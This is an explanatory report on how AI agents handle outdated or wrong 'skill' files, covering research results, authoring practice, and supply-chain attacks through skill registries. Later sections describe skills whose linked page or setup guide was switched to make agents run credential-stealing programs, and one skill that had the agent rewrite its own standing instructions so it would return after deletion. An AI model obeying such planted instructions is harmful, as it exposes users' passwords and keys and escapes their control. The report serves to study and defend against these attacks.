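The agents read the skill in 97.1% of the pairs, so the models differed mainly in how they reacted to the error. When an agent followed an error, the loss was about the same for all three models, between 0.35 and 0.39 points. DeepSeek gained little from the repairs because it followed errors less often. In the runs where an agent recovered, it first spent an average of 12.3 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path.

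The researchers designed the tasks to make agents run into the errors, so these percentages don't estimate how often such errors cause trouble in ordinary use.

### Features that exist only in the documentation

The most damaging type of inconsistency was documentation of a feature that the code doesn't provide. It accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent followed an error and failed. Haiku followed this type of error in 50% of its runs, compared with 30% across all types. DeepSeek did so in 22%, compared with 12% across all types.

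Agents did much better when the documentation and the code described the same behavior differently, recovering in 13 of 18 runs. Those runs come from only two tasks, with nine pairs each, so the rate could easily be different with more tasks.

A likely explanation is that a missing feature often causes no visible failure. If the bubble-chart script doesn't sort its data, it still draws a chart and reports no error. An agent that has read that the script sorts has no reason to doubt it unless it reads the script or runs it again with the rows in a different order. By contrast, when two files describe the same behavior differently, an agent can see the contradiction by opening both.

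### Whether better models will solve the problem

DeepSeek scored highest without a skill, followed the fewest errors and recovered from the most. This may mean that stronger agents recover from wrong skills, so these will matter less as models improve. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar result for irrelevant skills. When agents could find only general-purpose skills that didn't fit the task, Claude did 3.0 points better than with no skills, while Kimi and Qwen did 2.0 and 0.8 points worse.

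The trend in WildSkills depends heavily on DeepSeek. Without a skill, Haiku scored higher than Qwen, but it followed errors in skills more often. None of the three is among the strongest current models, and WildSkills tested Qwen in a compressed form and DeepSeek without its reasoning mode.

The other reading is that an agent can recover only if something contradicts the skill, such as an error message, a second document or a script that doesn't do what its description says. Every WildSkills task included a contradiction, because an inconsistency is by definition a conflict between two claims. The payroll skill contains no contradiction, so a stronger model that relied on that file alone would make the same mistake.

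The WildSkills data therefore bear only on the first reading, and only for errors that leave some evidence in the skill or its environment. They don't test the second reading, although it would predict the high failure rate for missing features. Other researchers, some using much stronger models, have tested agents on wrong information that causes no error.

### Wrong information that causes no error

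*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tested the effect of incorrect skills in a small experiment. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 tasks from the AppWorld benchmark. It succeeded 40.0% of the time with the correct skills, 20.0% with the incorrect ones and 23.0% with none. The difference between 20.0% and 23.0% could be chance, but the agent lost the whole benefit of having a skill, and it evidently didn't spot the bad rules often enough to make up for them.

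Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how six models handled tool errors in multi-step tasks. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Some of these calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and others returned a value in the right format with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real error.

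Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions of the same models. Kraishan also instructed one pair of models to check every result. Their detection rates rose by 0.6 and 2.5 points, increases small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment closest to a stale skill comes from Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They gave agents documentation for nine public research databases and asked how many records matched certain conditions. In one version, they changed the name of a single search filter. All nine databases ignore the unknown filter, count the records without it and report success, so the counts can be far too large. In a separate test of one such mistake, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records when the right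 answer was 4,225.

With correct documentation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna answered every question correctly. When the documentation gave the wrong filter name, Sol and Terra each gave a wrong count in 48.9% of runs, Luna did in 75.6%, and seven models with downloadable weights did in an average of 89.8%. Stronger models did better, as the first reading predicts, but even the best were wrong in about half of their runs.

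Their advantage may have come partly from already knowing these databases. Dip and colleagues also tested models on an invented catalog, which none could have seen in training, and made its server miscount without reporting an error. Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of those runs, compared with an average of 74.0% for the seven open models.

Agents accept outdated facts especially easily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of agents' web searches. Some of the new values had once been true or were easy to confuse with the right answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Across 14 models, agents repeated such values 68.0% of the time, but they repeated values taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, only 12.6% of the time. Unlike "11", a former chancellor's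 name looks just like a correct answer.

Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, repeated the plausible false values about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false value in the search results 33.3% to 40.0% of the time.

### When agents have the contradiction in reach

Agents may also fail to look for evidence that is available. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six short notes from earlier work and let them look up the source records behind two of them. One note warned against repeating a discount because the discount had lost customers. In some runs, a later record withdrew the warning. The six models in the main experiment included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

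Agents looked up the source of the warning in about one run in five. When the warning was out of date, 77.3% of their decisions still followed it. But in all 32 runs where an agent looked up the right record, it followed the newer information. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices with that record, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current information, up from 34 of 150.

These agents would revise their conclusions, but they used their lookups on other notes. They did better with more lookups, choosing the right record 88.7% of the time when they had four. An agent following a skill has a harder job because skills often don't link their claims to a source.

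Other agents see the conflict and follow the outdated text anyway. Xu and Wu (2026) tested coding agents' standing instruction files in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another, for example printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

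The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly did what the file specified. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction file entering the context as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. This explanation may apply less to skills, since an agent often opens SKILL.md with a tool.

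Following the file was also a defensible choice. A project's owner has the right to prefer printing, and an agent can't be sure that the file, rather than the code, is out of date. When a sentence in the user's own instructions gave existing code precedence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, up from 4.2% without it. The agents needed to know which source had authority, and for a wage limit that source is the official table.

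For 13 days after Supabase, a database software company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its skill files still described the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. An agent that followed the file would have avoided the correct code for the dashboard.

Withholding a suspect number from GPT models prevented more wrong answers than only warning them about it. In the invented-catalog test, Dip and colleagues had a program check each count for consistency and warn the agent when the check failed. Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Terra's fell only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and Luna's rose slightly. When the program withheld the suspect number instead of just warning about it, no GPT model gave a wrong answer in more than 1.4% of runs. However, withholding the number often leaves an agent with no answer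 to give.

An agent recovers best when the message that exposes an error also contains the correct value. On the public databases, the program compared each request with the database's published list of filters. When it rejected an unknown name, it also returned the valid ones. The three GPT models' wrong answers fell from an average of 57.8% to 8.9%, and 90.4% of their answers were correct. The list helped less on four databases where the filter belongs inside a search phrase. The open models were still wrong in 29% to 57% of runs there, compared with 0% to 6% on the other five.

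## Whether to write facts into a skill or point to their source

A skill's author can prevent some of these errors by leaving facts that may change out of the file and saying where to look them up. Authors disagree about when to do this. Some want short skills that refer agents to official documentation. Others think addresses, formats and figures are the main reason to have a skill, because an agent would otherwise have to spend time finding them.

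### The case for pointing

Anthropic tells skill authors, "Don't include information that will become outdated." Its example is a web service that changes versions. In the bad skill, the author has agents use the old interface before August 2025 and the new one afterwards, so an agent needs to know the current date. The recommended skill gives the address of version 2 under the heading "Current method" and lists version 1 as "deprecated 2025-08" under "Old patterns".

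The rewrite removes the need to know the date, but the address under "Current method" is still an embedded fact and will be wrong when the provider closes version 2. The only date in the recommended skill belongs to the old method, which can no longer change. An author who applied the rule strictly would have left out the address and referred agents to the provider's documentation.

In *Problems with product skills*, on I'd Rather Be Writing, technical writer Tom Johnson argues that the skills software companies publish for their customers should mainly direct agents to the documentation. Any technical detail in such a skill duplicates the documentation, and the two drift apart when the product changes. An agent may then act on either version, depending on which it opened. A skill that mainly points to the documentation has less text that can go out of date. For large product catalogs, he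 thinks companies also need automated drift detection.

Johnson also doubts that a skill made only of links is worth having. Documentation search tools already find the relevant passages, and some websites publish a file called llms.txt that lists their pages for language models. He thinks a skill has to supply judgment that the model lacks, such as how to choose between two approaches. But human readers need that judgment too, so he asks why a company wouldn't put it in the documentation. This argument is strong for product skills but weaker for a company's own procedures, because something like the payroll manager's approval rule has no public documentation to go into.

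Waldek Mastykarz, a developer advocate at Microsoft, gives another reason to leave facts out. In Microsoft's *Stop overloading your skills* (2026), he argues that most skills repeat what models learned in training and take up context needed for other material. He recommends running typical tasks without the skill first, writing down only what the model gets wrong, and then measuring again.

That method makes a skill shorter but can also make the skill go stale faster. One of the things Mastykarz expects to remain is a change "too recent for training data". Such changes often concern fast-moving products, so the facts that his test keeps may be the ones most likely to change again. The test's results can also go out of date. He advises authors to leave out a version number if the model already picks the right one, but a model that picks the right version in June may still pick that version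 in December, after a newer release.

### The case for writing facts in

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *SkillClaw*. Their system, built at Alibaba, collects records of many users' sessions and has a language model revise the skills that the users share. The model is instructed to keep correct endpoints, ports, data formats and tool names, described there as "the skill's core value". If an agent failed because it ignored a correct address, the model must not replace the address with advice to read a source file, such as "go read utils.py". Ma and colleagues want the skill to save agents from having to look up the address.

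They allow one exception, which is that the editing model should correct the skill if several sessions fail with the old value and succeed after finding a new one. This works for a port number, because a wrong port produces an error, but it would not work for the payroll skill, where every session using last year's wage limit would appear to succeed.

In a six-day simulation with eight users, scores rose by 6.3 to 11.8 percentage points in the four task categories that Ma and colleagues report. This is indirect evidence for writing facts into a skill, because many of the accepted revisions changed the order of work or added checks on input files. The clearest example of an added fact comes from a task on Slack messages, where agents had been finding the right port by trial and error until a revision put it in the skill.

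The system adopts a revision only if it beats the existing skill in a test that night. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared skills do not get worse over time. This is true only while the services stay the same, because a revision that wins the test can be out of date a few days later.

Much of this disagreement comes from thinking about different kinds of facts. Johnson is thinking of a public product with maintained documentation. The port in the Slack example is a detail of one local setup, and an agent without the skill has to discover it by experiment or by reading code. A skill can't point to a page for such a detail if nobody maintains one.

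A skill can also hold a library of facts. *Corpus2Skill* (Sun, Wei and Hsieh, 2026) turned 6,221 customer-support articles from the WixQA benchmark into a tree of skills. A program grouped the articles by topic, and a language model summarized each group. An agent reads the summaries to decide where to look, then fetches the full articles by their identifiers. It must base every claim on an article, never on a summary.

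On 200 test questions, answers produced with the skill tree scored 0.767 out of 1 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.705 for an agent that ran its own searches. They cost 15.3 cents per question, against 8.2 cents for the searching agent and 0.7 cents for a single ordinary search. Across eleven collections of documents, the skill tree did significantly better than the best alternative on five, about the same on three and worse on three. One of the three where it did worse was a collection of similar tables, where ordinary search worked better.

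*Corpus2Skill* combines the two positions, since its summaries point to a stored copy of the articles. If the company corrects an article on its website, the agent sees the correction only after somebody updates the copy. The test measured how well agents find things in a fixed set of articles, so it does not show how long the copy stays accurate.

### What a fresh copy saves

*Repo2Skill-Evo*, the maintenance benchmark, provides the most direct comparison of a copy with its source. Duan and colleagues chose ten of its repositories at random and set one task for each. GPT-5.4 attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, and the researchers scored the results by hand from 0 to 10, using criteria hidden from the model.

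| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither skill nor source code | 5.88 |
| Skill only | 8.68 |
| Source code only | 8.64 |
| Both | 9.01 |

Agents used an average of 51,821 tokens with the skill alone and 272,620 with the source code alone. The skill raised the average score from 4.48 to 8.46 on the five repositories with the lowest scores without help, and from 7.28 to 8.89 on the other five. The larger gain on the first five supports Mastykarz's advice to write skills for the gaps in a model's knowledge.

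However, these skills were tested under the best conditions, because each one matched the version of the software that the agent was using. By a rough calculation, a little staleness would change the result. Suppose that on a share *p* of tasks, a stale line cancels everything the skill would have added, so the score falls to 5.88. The skill's average becomes 8.68 − 2.80*p*, which drops below the source code's 8.64 once *p* passes 1.4%, or about one task in seventy. With only ten tasks, the gap of 0.04 is too small to mean anything by itself. Quality is therefore a poor reason to prefer the skill over the source code, and the stronger reason is that the skill saves 220,000 tokens on each run.

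An agent can also get much of that saving without fully trusting the copy, by using the skill to learn which function matters and then opening only the file that defines it. The condition with both skill and source was close to this approach. It scored highest and used slightly fewer tokens than the source alone, although a lead of about 0.4 points on ten tasks is weak evidence.

### What authors do

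Skill authors use both approaches. *From Registry to Repository* examined 180 software-engineering skills, sampled evenly from 18 fields, and found that 38% listed facts or default values. It also found that 72% directed agents to other material, including outside documentation and files in the skill's own folder. Pointing to a file in the same folder keeps SKILL.md short, but it doesn't make the facts more current, because that file is only as current as its last edit.

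Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, checked how well skill authors follow published advice. They reduced 29 online guides to 26 recommendations, keeping the majority view where guides contradicted each other, and treated each violation as a "smell", a term programmers use for signs of poor quality. They then used a program to look for smells in 238 popular skills, one from each repository. Only one skill had none, and the average was 10.5.

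The program found time-sensitive information in just 6 of the 238 skills. This is weak evidence that skills follow Anthropic's rule, because the program counts information as time-sensitive only if the agent has to know the current time to use it. That definition covers "Before August 2025, use the old API" but not the payroll skill's undated limit of $176,100 or the address under "Current method". A reader can see the problem in the six cases, but undated facts could be common among the other 232 skills. The program's accuracy on this smell is also uncertain, because the set that Hong and colleagues labeled by hand to test it contained only two examples.

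Skill authors rarely remove what they have written. Hong and colleagues followed 142 of the skills through every saved version and found no sign that smells became less common. *From Registry to Repository* describes local maintenance as "overwhelmingly additive". In a sample of 256 skills that their owners had written and later changed, the owners had revised the facts and explanations in 32.5%. They had updated only 3.9% to keep up with a new release of outside software, although they had edited 24.3% for a renamed item or a replaced tool. The researchers compared only the first and last versions of each skill, so they would have missed any line added and later deleted.

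Corrections to a skill also often fail to reach adopted copies. Of the 1,295 registry skills in the study that adopters had left unedited, 40.2% had a newer version in the registry. In another 689 cases, both the adopted copy and the original had changed, and 62.3% of the adopted copies had diverged without taking the original's update. Even if an author promptly fixes a fact written into a skill, many users will still have the old one. If the skill points to a maintained page instead, even an old copy leads to the new figure.

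### Medicine: rules that agents do not look up

A pointer helps only if the agent follows it. *MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fail to use a rule they have been given. Its benchmark has 331 medical and biomedical tasks, including doing clinical calculations, choosing studies for a review, and judging laboratory evidence about genetic variants. In the main experiment, nine models attempted 154 of the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex.

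| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No skill | 19.4% |
| Skill available, and the agent decides whether to use it | 38.4% |
| The same, with general encouragement to use skills | 46.6% |
| Explicit instruction to read the skill and apply its steps | 82.3% |

The gap between 38.4% and 82.3% overstates the problem in ordinary work, because Hua and colleagues kept tasks that an agent had failed when left alone and completed when directed to the skill. The differences between products are still informative. With the same models and skills, agents that could choose whether to open the skill did so in 12% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. Moving a fact out of SKILL.md adds another step that an agent may skip.

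Agents that opened the file did not always follow it either. One task asked for a patient's delta gap, which doctors use to interpret acid levels in the blood. The patient's sodium was 130, chloride 96 and bicarbonate 12, which gives an anion gap of 130 − (96 + 12) = 22. The skill defined the delta gap as the anion gap minus 12, so the answer was 10. The agent read this rule and called it "unambiguous", but then used a different definition from memory, which also subtracts the fall in bicarbonate, and answered −2.

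Both definitions are in use, so looking the term up elsewhere would not have shown which one the task required. Whoever sets the procedure makes that choice, just as the payroll manager chooses the approver. Choices like these belong in the skill, and the agent should have followed the one written there.

Hua and colleagues then tried to improve the skills. For each training task, they compared a run in which the agent decided for itself with one in which it had explicit instructions. A language model identified the rule the agent had missed and rewrote the skill's description and body to make that rule harder to miss. On 87 new tasks, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 100% for GPT-5.5 and from 41.4% to 96.6% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The revised skills also helped other models, and they helped in Codex as well as Claude Code.

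One revision followed a wrong answer about genetic variants from an agent that had read only SKILL.md. Given explicit instructions, the agent went on to read five reference files and answered correctly. The revised skill therefore has agents open the relevant reference files first, with a warning against "answering from this SKILL.md alone".

The warning is good advice for finding a rule, but it would be easy to mistake for a check that the rule is current. The five files are part of the skill's folder, so an agent could read them all, truthfully report that it had consulted the reference rules, and still apply rules that the issuing body had since replaced.

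### How a revised standard reaches the copy

The genetic-variant tasks use a framework from ClinGen, a US program that develops standards for deciding whether a variant causes disease. The code PS3 marks laboratory evidence that a variant is harmful, and BS3 marks evidence that it is harmless. Each piece of evidence also has a strength, such as "strong" or "supporting".

This framework revises an earlier rule. American guidelines from 2015 classed a well-established laboratory test as strong evidence by default. ClinGen later made the strength depend on how well the laboratory had validated its test. A skill copied from the 2015 text would still contain the correct codes, but an agent following it could rate the evidence too highly. In the *MedSkill-E²* tasks where a laboratory had validated its test on ten variants, the right answer was "supporting". In one set of runs, agents answered "strong"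 on three of these tasks, which is also the answer under the older default.

Suppose that ClinGen now changed the required number of validation variants. The change would have no automatic route into these skills:

1. The rules are in the reference files, and the method for improving skills edits only the text of SKILL.md.
2. The agents work in containers with no access to outside sources, so they cannot see the new standard.
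3. A reviewing model checks that each revision has support in the skill's original materials. A correct new threshold would have none, so the reviewer should reject it.
4. The program that scores the answers uses fixed rules, so it would mark an agent that somehow applied the new threshold as wrong.

These are reasonable choices for an experiment on whether agents use the rules they have. Hua and colleagues warn against using the skills in patient care without independent clinical validation. A hospital that adopted the same arrangement would need someone to follow ClinGen's announcements, edit the reference files and update the tests. Then everyone with an installed copy would have to replace it.

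Copying can also introduce an error when the standard hasn't changed. ClinGen's framework uses a ratio called OddsPath, which has to be above a threshold to support PS3 and below one to support BS3. In one revised skill, the rewriting model wrote "greater than" for both. The reviewing model caught the mistake in one draft but passed it in another, and agents using the faulty skill answered all 13 validation tasks correctly. On the test tasks, correct answers fell from 27 to 22 out of 27. Other mistakes contributed to that drop, including agents not opening the files they needed.

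A partial copy may discourage an agent from opening the full rule. In three tasks on choosing evidence that allowed only randomized trials, agents using a revised skill wrongly accepted studies that had assigned patients to treatments alternately. The agents ran on a preview version of a model called Atria. With the original skill, they had read the reference file on study design and excluded these studies. With the revised skill, they opened no files, possibly because its new description included enough of the rule to make further reading seem unnecessary. Across the three models tested, only 5 answers went from right to wrong, while 117 went from wrong to right. This particular error did not return when the researchers repeated the process with Atria's released version.

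### Sorting the contents of a skill

The evidence supports keeping stable procedure and the owner's own decisions in the skill, and keeping facts that other people can change in a maintained source, with a pointer from the step that needs them. If the agent cannot reach such a source, the skill should hold a copy of the facts with its date and origin.

| Content | Where to put it | Example |
|---|---|---|
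| A decision or definition that the owner sets | In the skill | Who approves the payroll, or which delta gap formula to use |
| A fact with a live source that the agent can reach | In the source, with a pointer | The Social Security wage limit |
| A fact with a live source that the agent cannot reach | In a dated copy | The same limit, for an agent with no network access |
| A fact that nobody records elsewhere | In the skill, with a date and a person to ask | The port of an internal service |

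The advice in *SkillClaw* fits the last row best. An agent can't look up a fact that isn't recorded anywhere else, and rediscovering it every time wastes effort. The value can still change, so the date and the name give the agent something to follow up on if the value stops working.

Applied to step 2 of the payroll skill, the rule gives:

```
2. Find the year in which the wages are paid. Look up that
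   year's Social Security rate and wage limit in the Social
   Security Administration's "Contribution and Benefit Base"
   table. Withhold at that rate until the employee's wages
   for the year reach the limit, then stop.
   If you cannot reach the table, open wage-limits.md.
```

The second file, wage-limits.md, holds the copy:

```
Copied from the Social Security Administration's table
on November 10, 2025.
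Wages paid in 2025: 6.2%, up to $176,100.
For any other year, ask the payroll manager.
```

The pointer names the table and the row so that the agent doesn't take the first figure on the page. The copy is in a separate file so that an agent with network access looks up the figure instead of using the copy. An agent preparing the September 2026 payroll would find $184,500 in the table. In a container without network access, it would find only the 2025 figure and have to ask for the 2026 one.

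A linked page can move, or its owner can change its content after somebody has approved the skill. For a single government table, these risks are small compared with the near certainty that the limit will change, but a dated copy may be better than a link to an unknown person's website.

The new step 2 still takes its method, withholding up to a limit, from tax law. The manager should therefore add a line telling the agent to stop and ask if the table has no limit for the year.

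## Skills that changed after they had been approved

A link to an official wage table carries little risk, but the risk is much higher when a stranger controls the linked page or the skill itself. In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported a demonstration in which its own harmless skill passed automated checks before AIR changed a web page the skill relied on. In August Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, reported that thieves had done something similar with real malware, by changing the skills themselves.

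### AIR's demonstration

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, asks the user about their brand and then builds a marketing web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills, which accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

Stitch needs extra software, and AIR's file sent agents to an outside page for installation instructions. The page's address looked like Stitch's, but AIR owned it. The link first led to Google's documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had agents download and run a program. The program only sent AIR the user's email address, and AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way.

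AIR is the only source for that count, and for the claims that some of the agents ran on corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of all of them. AIR also had a commercial interest, since it was launching its own marketplace for skills.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the proposal on GitHub to add the skill to the collection, the review and the file itself. On September 23, three months after AIR's report, the file was still there. It contained no harmful line, and the only thing wrong with it was the address it gave. Hoppe thinks a competent author with honest aims could have written the same setup instructions. For example, AIR has agents treat the Stitch documentation as "the ground truth" because the software is new and still changing, which is also a good reason to point an agent to an official wage table.

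The file cannot show what the outside page contained in May or June, or how many agents opened it, so AIR is the only source for both the switch and the count. The weakness itself is better established. The Hacker News notes that others had demonstrated it independently, and that Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that a linked page can change after somebody has vetted a skill.

Strictly speaking, AIR's skill had a fault when the collection accepted it, because its link did not match Google's own address for Stitch. A reviewer could have found this by looking up Google's address, but opening the link would have shown the right documentation.

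### The Paperclip copies on skills.sh

Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills. On July 2, 2026, an attacker set up a GitHub organization with almost the same name as Paperclip's and copied the project's entire source code into it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a dated history of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a check of the skill files would have found that day |
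|---|---|---|
| July 5 | The registry skills.sh first showed installs of the copied skills | Exact copies of the genuine skills |
| July 6 | The attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the repository | Still exact copies |
| July 11 | The attacker added a harmful setup guide to the skills | Instructions to run the attacker's program |
| August 2 | The registry and GitHub removed the skills | Nothing, except in copies that people already had |

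Each skill's main file, SKILL.md, still described ordinary Paperclip tasks. The harmful instructions were in the setup guide, which an agent opens only when it has to install Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the SKILL.md files after July 11 could therefore have missed them. The guide had agents run a program that searched more than 100 places on a computer for access keys, passwords and similar secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

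The same attacker published two infected packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, but the harmful skills stayed available for 22 days. The comparison is a little unfair to skills.sh, because the packages contained the stealing program itself, while the skills contained only written instructions for fetching it.

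By August 2, the install counters for this family of skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not the number of users, and it does not know how many victims there were. Six of the skills appeared together on the registry's trending list, and several had individual counters near 300,000. If most people installed all six at once, 1.7 million would come to about 283,000 installs of the whole set, which fits those counters. The number of people may be smaller still, since one computer can install the same skill many times. An install alone did not cause a theft, because an agent also had to run the program.

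Most of the installs probably came after the change and were therefore of the harmful version, so the install count in late July was not a good reason to trust the skills. On July 11 the trending list, which covers 24 hours, showed 46,600 installs for the six skills combined. If they had gained that many on each of the six days before, the total would have been about 280,000, or 16% of the final figure.

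### What the registries could not remove

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took down the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. This stopped new installs from those pages but did not remove copies already on people's computers. Users must delete those by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Copies of the instructions may also remain in other people's repositories and on sites that collect skills.

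Deleting the folder doesn't undo a theft either. Zenity Labs advises people to treat a computer as compromised if the program ran on it. If they can't rule out that it ran, they should replace every password and key it could have reached. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes another skill from Zenity's research that had the agent rewrite its own standing instructions so that the skill would come back after it was deleted.

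AIR's skill was still public in September, and anyone who installed it then was trusting whatever AIR chose to keep at the address. A search for harmful code would not have given anyone a reason to take the skill down.

### What the signs of trust showed

People who install a skill rarely read all of it. They look at how popular it is, whether it passed a scan and where it comes from. All three looked good in AIR's case.

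The registry's entry for the skill, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), showed 42,300 GitHub stars and 39,900 installs. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark for a whole repository, so every skill in the collection has the same star count. The collection already had about 36,000 stars when AIR proposed its skill, so most of the 42,300 were given before the skill was added. The install count is specific to the skill, but it doesn't confirm AIR's 26,000, since some installs may have come after AIR published its report and an install does not mean that the agent followed the link.

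Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a scan result displayed on skills.sh, rates AIR's skill "SAFE" and is dated May 2, the day the registry first listed the skill. The scanner detected that the skill has agents install missing software, but it assessed only the files. It could not have covered a page that AIR had not yet written.

On April 23 Gen Agent Trust Hub passed a skill of the same name in a different repository. That scan did consider the outside address but accepted it as "the vendor's domain", a mistake that had nothing to do with time. A scanner that compared the address with Google's own could have raised an alarm the same day.

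Scanners also gave different verdicts on nearly the same text. Four days earlier, the registry ClawHub had scanned an almost identical skill with another name, whose connection to AIR is unclear. The verdict in ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) is "suspicious", with medium confidence. The scanner flagged the publisher's failure to declare what software the agent would install and that the skill needed a secret key, but it didn't flag the address. The scan result advised users to verify the source of the software first. Following that advice would have exposed the false address.

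In late November 2026, ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reported on a campaign in which attackers spread infected copies of well-known skills. AIR had found the malware in 487 public repositories. One infected skill was still in a public directory with passes from three automated security services. It is unclear whether the skill changed after those checks or all three missed the malware.

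GitHub and skills.sh were both the genuine sites, but a familiar host shows only where a file was stored, and almost anybody can store a file there. On July 5, the useful evidence about the Paperclip copies was that the organization's name was slightly wrong and that the organization was three days old. Even the right name is not conclusive. In the November campaign, twenty of the infected repositories belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen.

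Zenity Labs also points to a line in the copied skills that calls skills.sh the "source of truth" for versions and updates. Like the word "verified" in the payroll report, the line adds no evidence, because a skill's author can write anything about which source is authoritative. Attackers have more reason than most authors to make such a claim.

### Why a clean check says little about a patient attacker

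Suppose that one new skill in a hundred comes from a publisher who plans to make it harmful later, and that a scanner never makes a mistake. All hundred are harmless on the first day, so the scanner passes all of them. The chance that a given skill's publisher has such a plan is 1% both before and after the scan. In the terms of the payroll example, the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, because an honest publisher and a patient attacker would submit the same files.

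Zenity Labs also found hundreds of reserved package names that had no content yet, which TechRadar reports were for future attacks. An empty package would pass almost any check of its contents.

A clean history is somewhat better evidence than passing a single check, because not every attacker will wait, but how much better is hard to judge. The Paperclip skills were clean for only six days, and the attacker was already adding harmful code to the rest of the repository on the second day. The Next Web describes the attacker as patient, but the delay may have been the time it took to finish the work.

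### Approval and drift

An approval applies to certain files as they were on a certain day. It holds later only if those files and everything outside them that they depend on are unchanged. AIR changed the outside page without changing its file, and the Paperclip attacker changed the files.

Ordinary drift invalidates an approval much as AIR did. If the finance lead had approved the payroll skill in November 2025, the approval would have been correct only until the wage limit rose in January. An agent opening either skill would see the approved text and no sign of the change.

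But the limit would have risen whether or not anybody had approved the skill, and the date was known in advance. An attacker chooses when to change a skill, and has more to gain from changing one that more people trust. A table of how often lines go out of date, like the one for the payroll skill, is no use for predicting when an attacker will change a skill.

The harm also differs in kind. A company can later correct the tax it underpaid because of a stale wage limit, but a thief may use a stolen key before anybody notices, and the key can open systems that have nothing to do with the skill. Drift probably affects many more skills, though, because it happens without anybody intending it.

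The remedies for stale and harmful skills can conflict. The owner of a stale skill will usually welcome a report of the error, and users need the corrected version as soon as possible. With the Paperclip copies, the publisher was the problem, and anyone who installed a clean copy on July 8 and updated it on July 12 would have replaced it with the harmful one. Pinning the July 8 version would have prevented that, but pinning would also have kept last year's wage limit in the payroll skill, and it would have had no effect on the page behind AIR's link.

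## What review and provenance can vouch for

Pinning only stops a skill's files from changing. Before relying on a skill, a user needs answers to five separate questions:

- Who wrote it?
- Are its files the same as when the author released them or somebody approved them?
- Is it safe to run?
- Does its procedure work?
- Are its facts current?

The original payroll skill has a known author, unaltered text, no harmful instructions and a sound method, but its wage limit is wrong in September 2026. A company could check the file carefully and still underpay its tax, because most checks cover only one or two of these points.

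| Measure | Author known | Unaltered | Safe to run | Procedure works | Facts current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, if the user knows whose key to expect | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pinned version | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Security scan | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Reading the files against a checklist | No | No | In part | In part | No |
| Test tasks before release | No | No | No | In part | Only if the expected answers are current |
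| Human approval of risky actions | No | No | In part | No | Only if the person looks the fact up |
| Proof that a skill keeps to its permissions | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Dated record of a fact's source | No | No | No | No | Until the next revision |

### Anthropic's process for organizations

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, starts with a risk rating. A skill is a high concern if it contains scripts, passwords, web addresses, instructions to hide actions from users, or references to tools on outside servers. It is a medium concern if it has an agent run commands or reach files outside the skill's own folder.

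The payroll skill as the manager first wrote it would probably be rated a medium concern, since an agent needs tools to load the pay data. Adding the web address of the official wage table raises the rating to high, which makes sense for security because AIR's attack went through a web address. But the rating doesn't count an undated $176,100 as a risk, so an administrator who looked only at the rating would prefer the outdated version.

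An eight-step checklist follows. The reviewer reads every file, runs any scripts in an isolated environment, searches for hidden instructions and signs of data theft, and confirms that web addresses lead to the expected domains. That last check could have exposed AIR's false address. None of the steps includes comparing a figure with its source.

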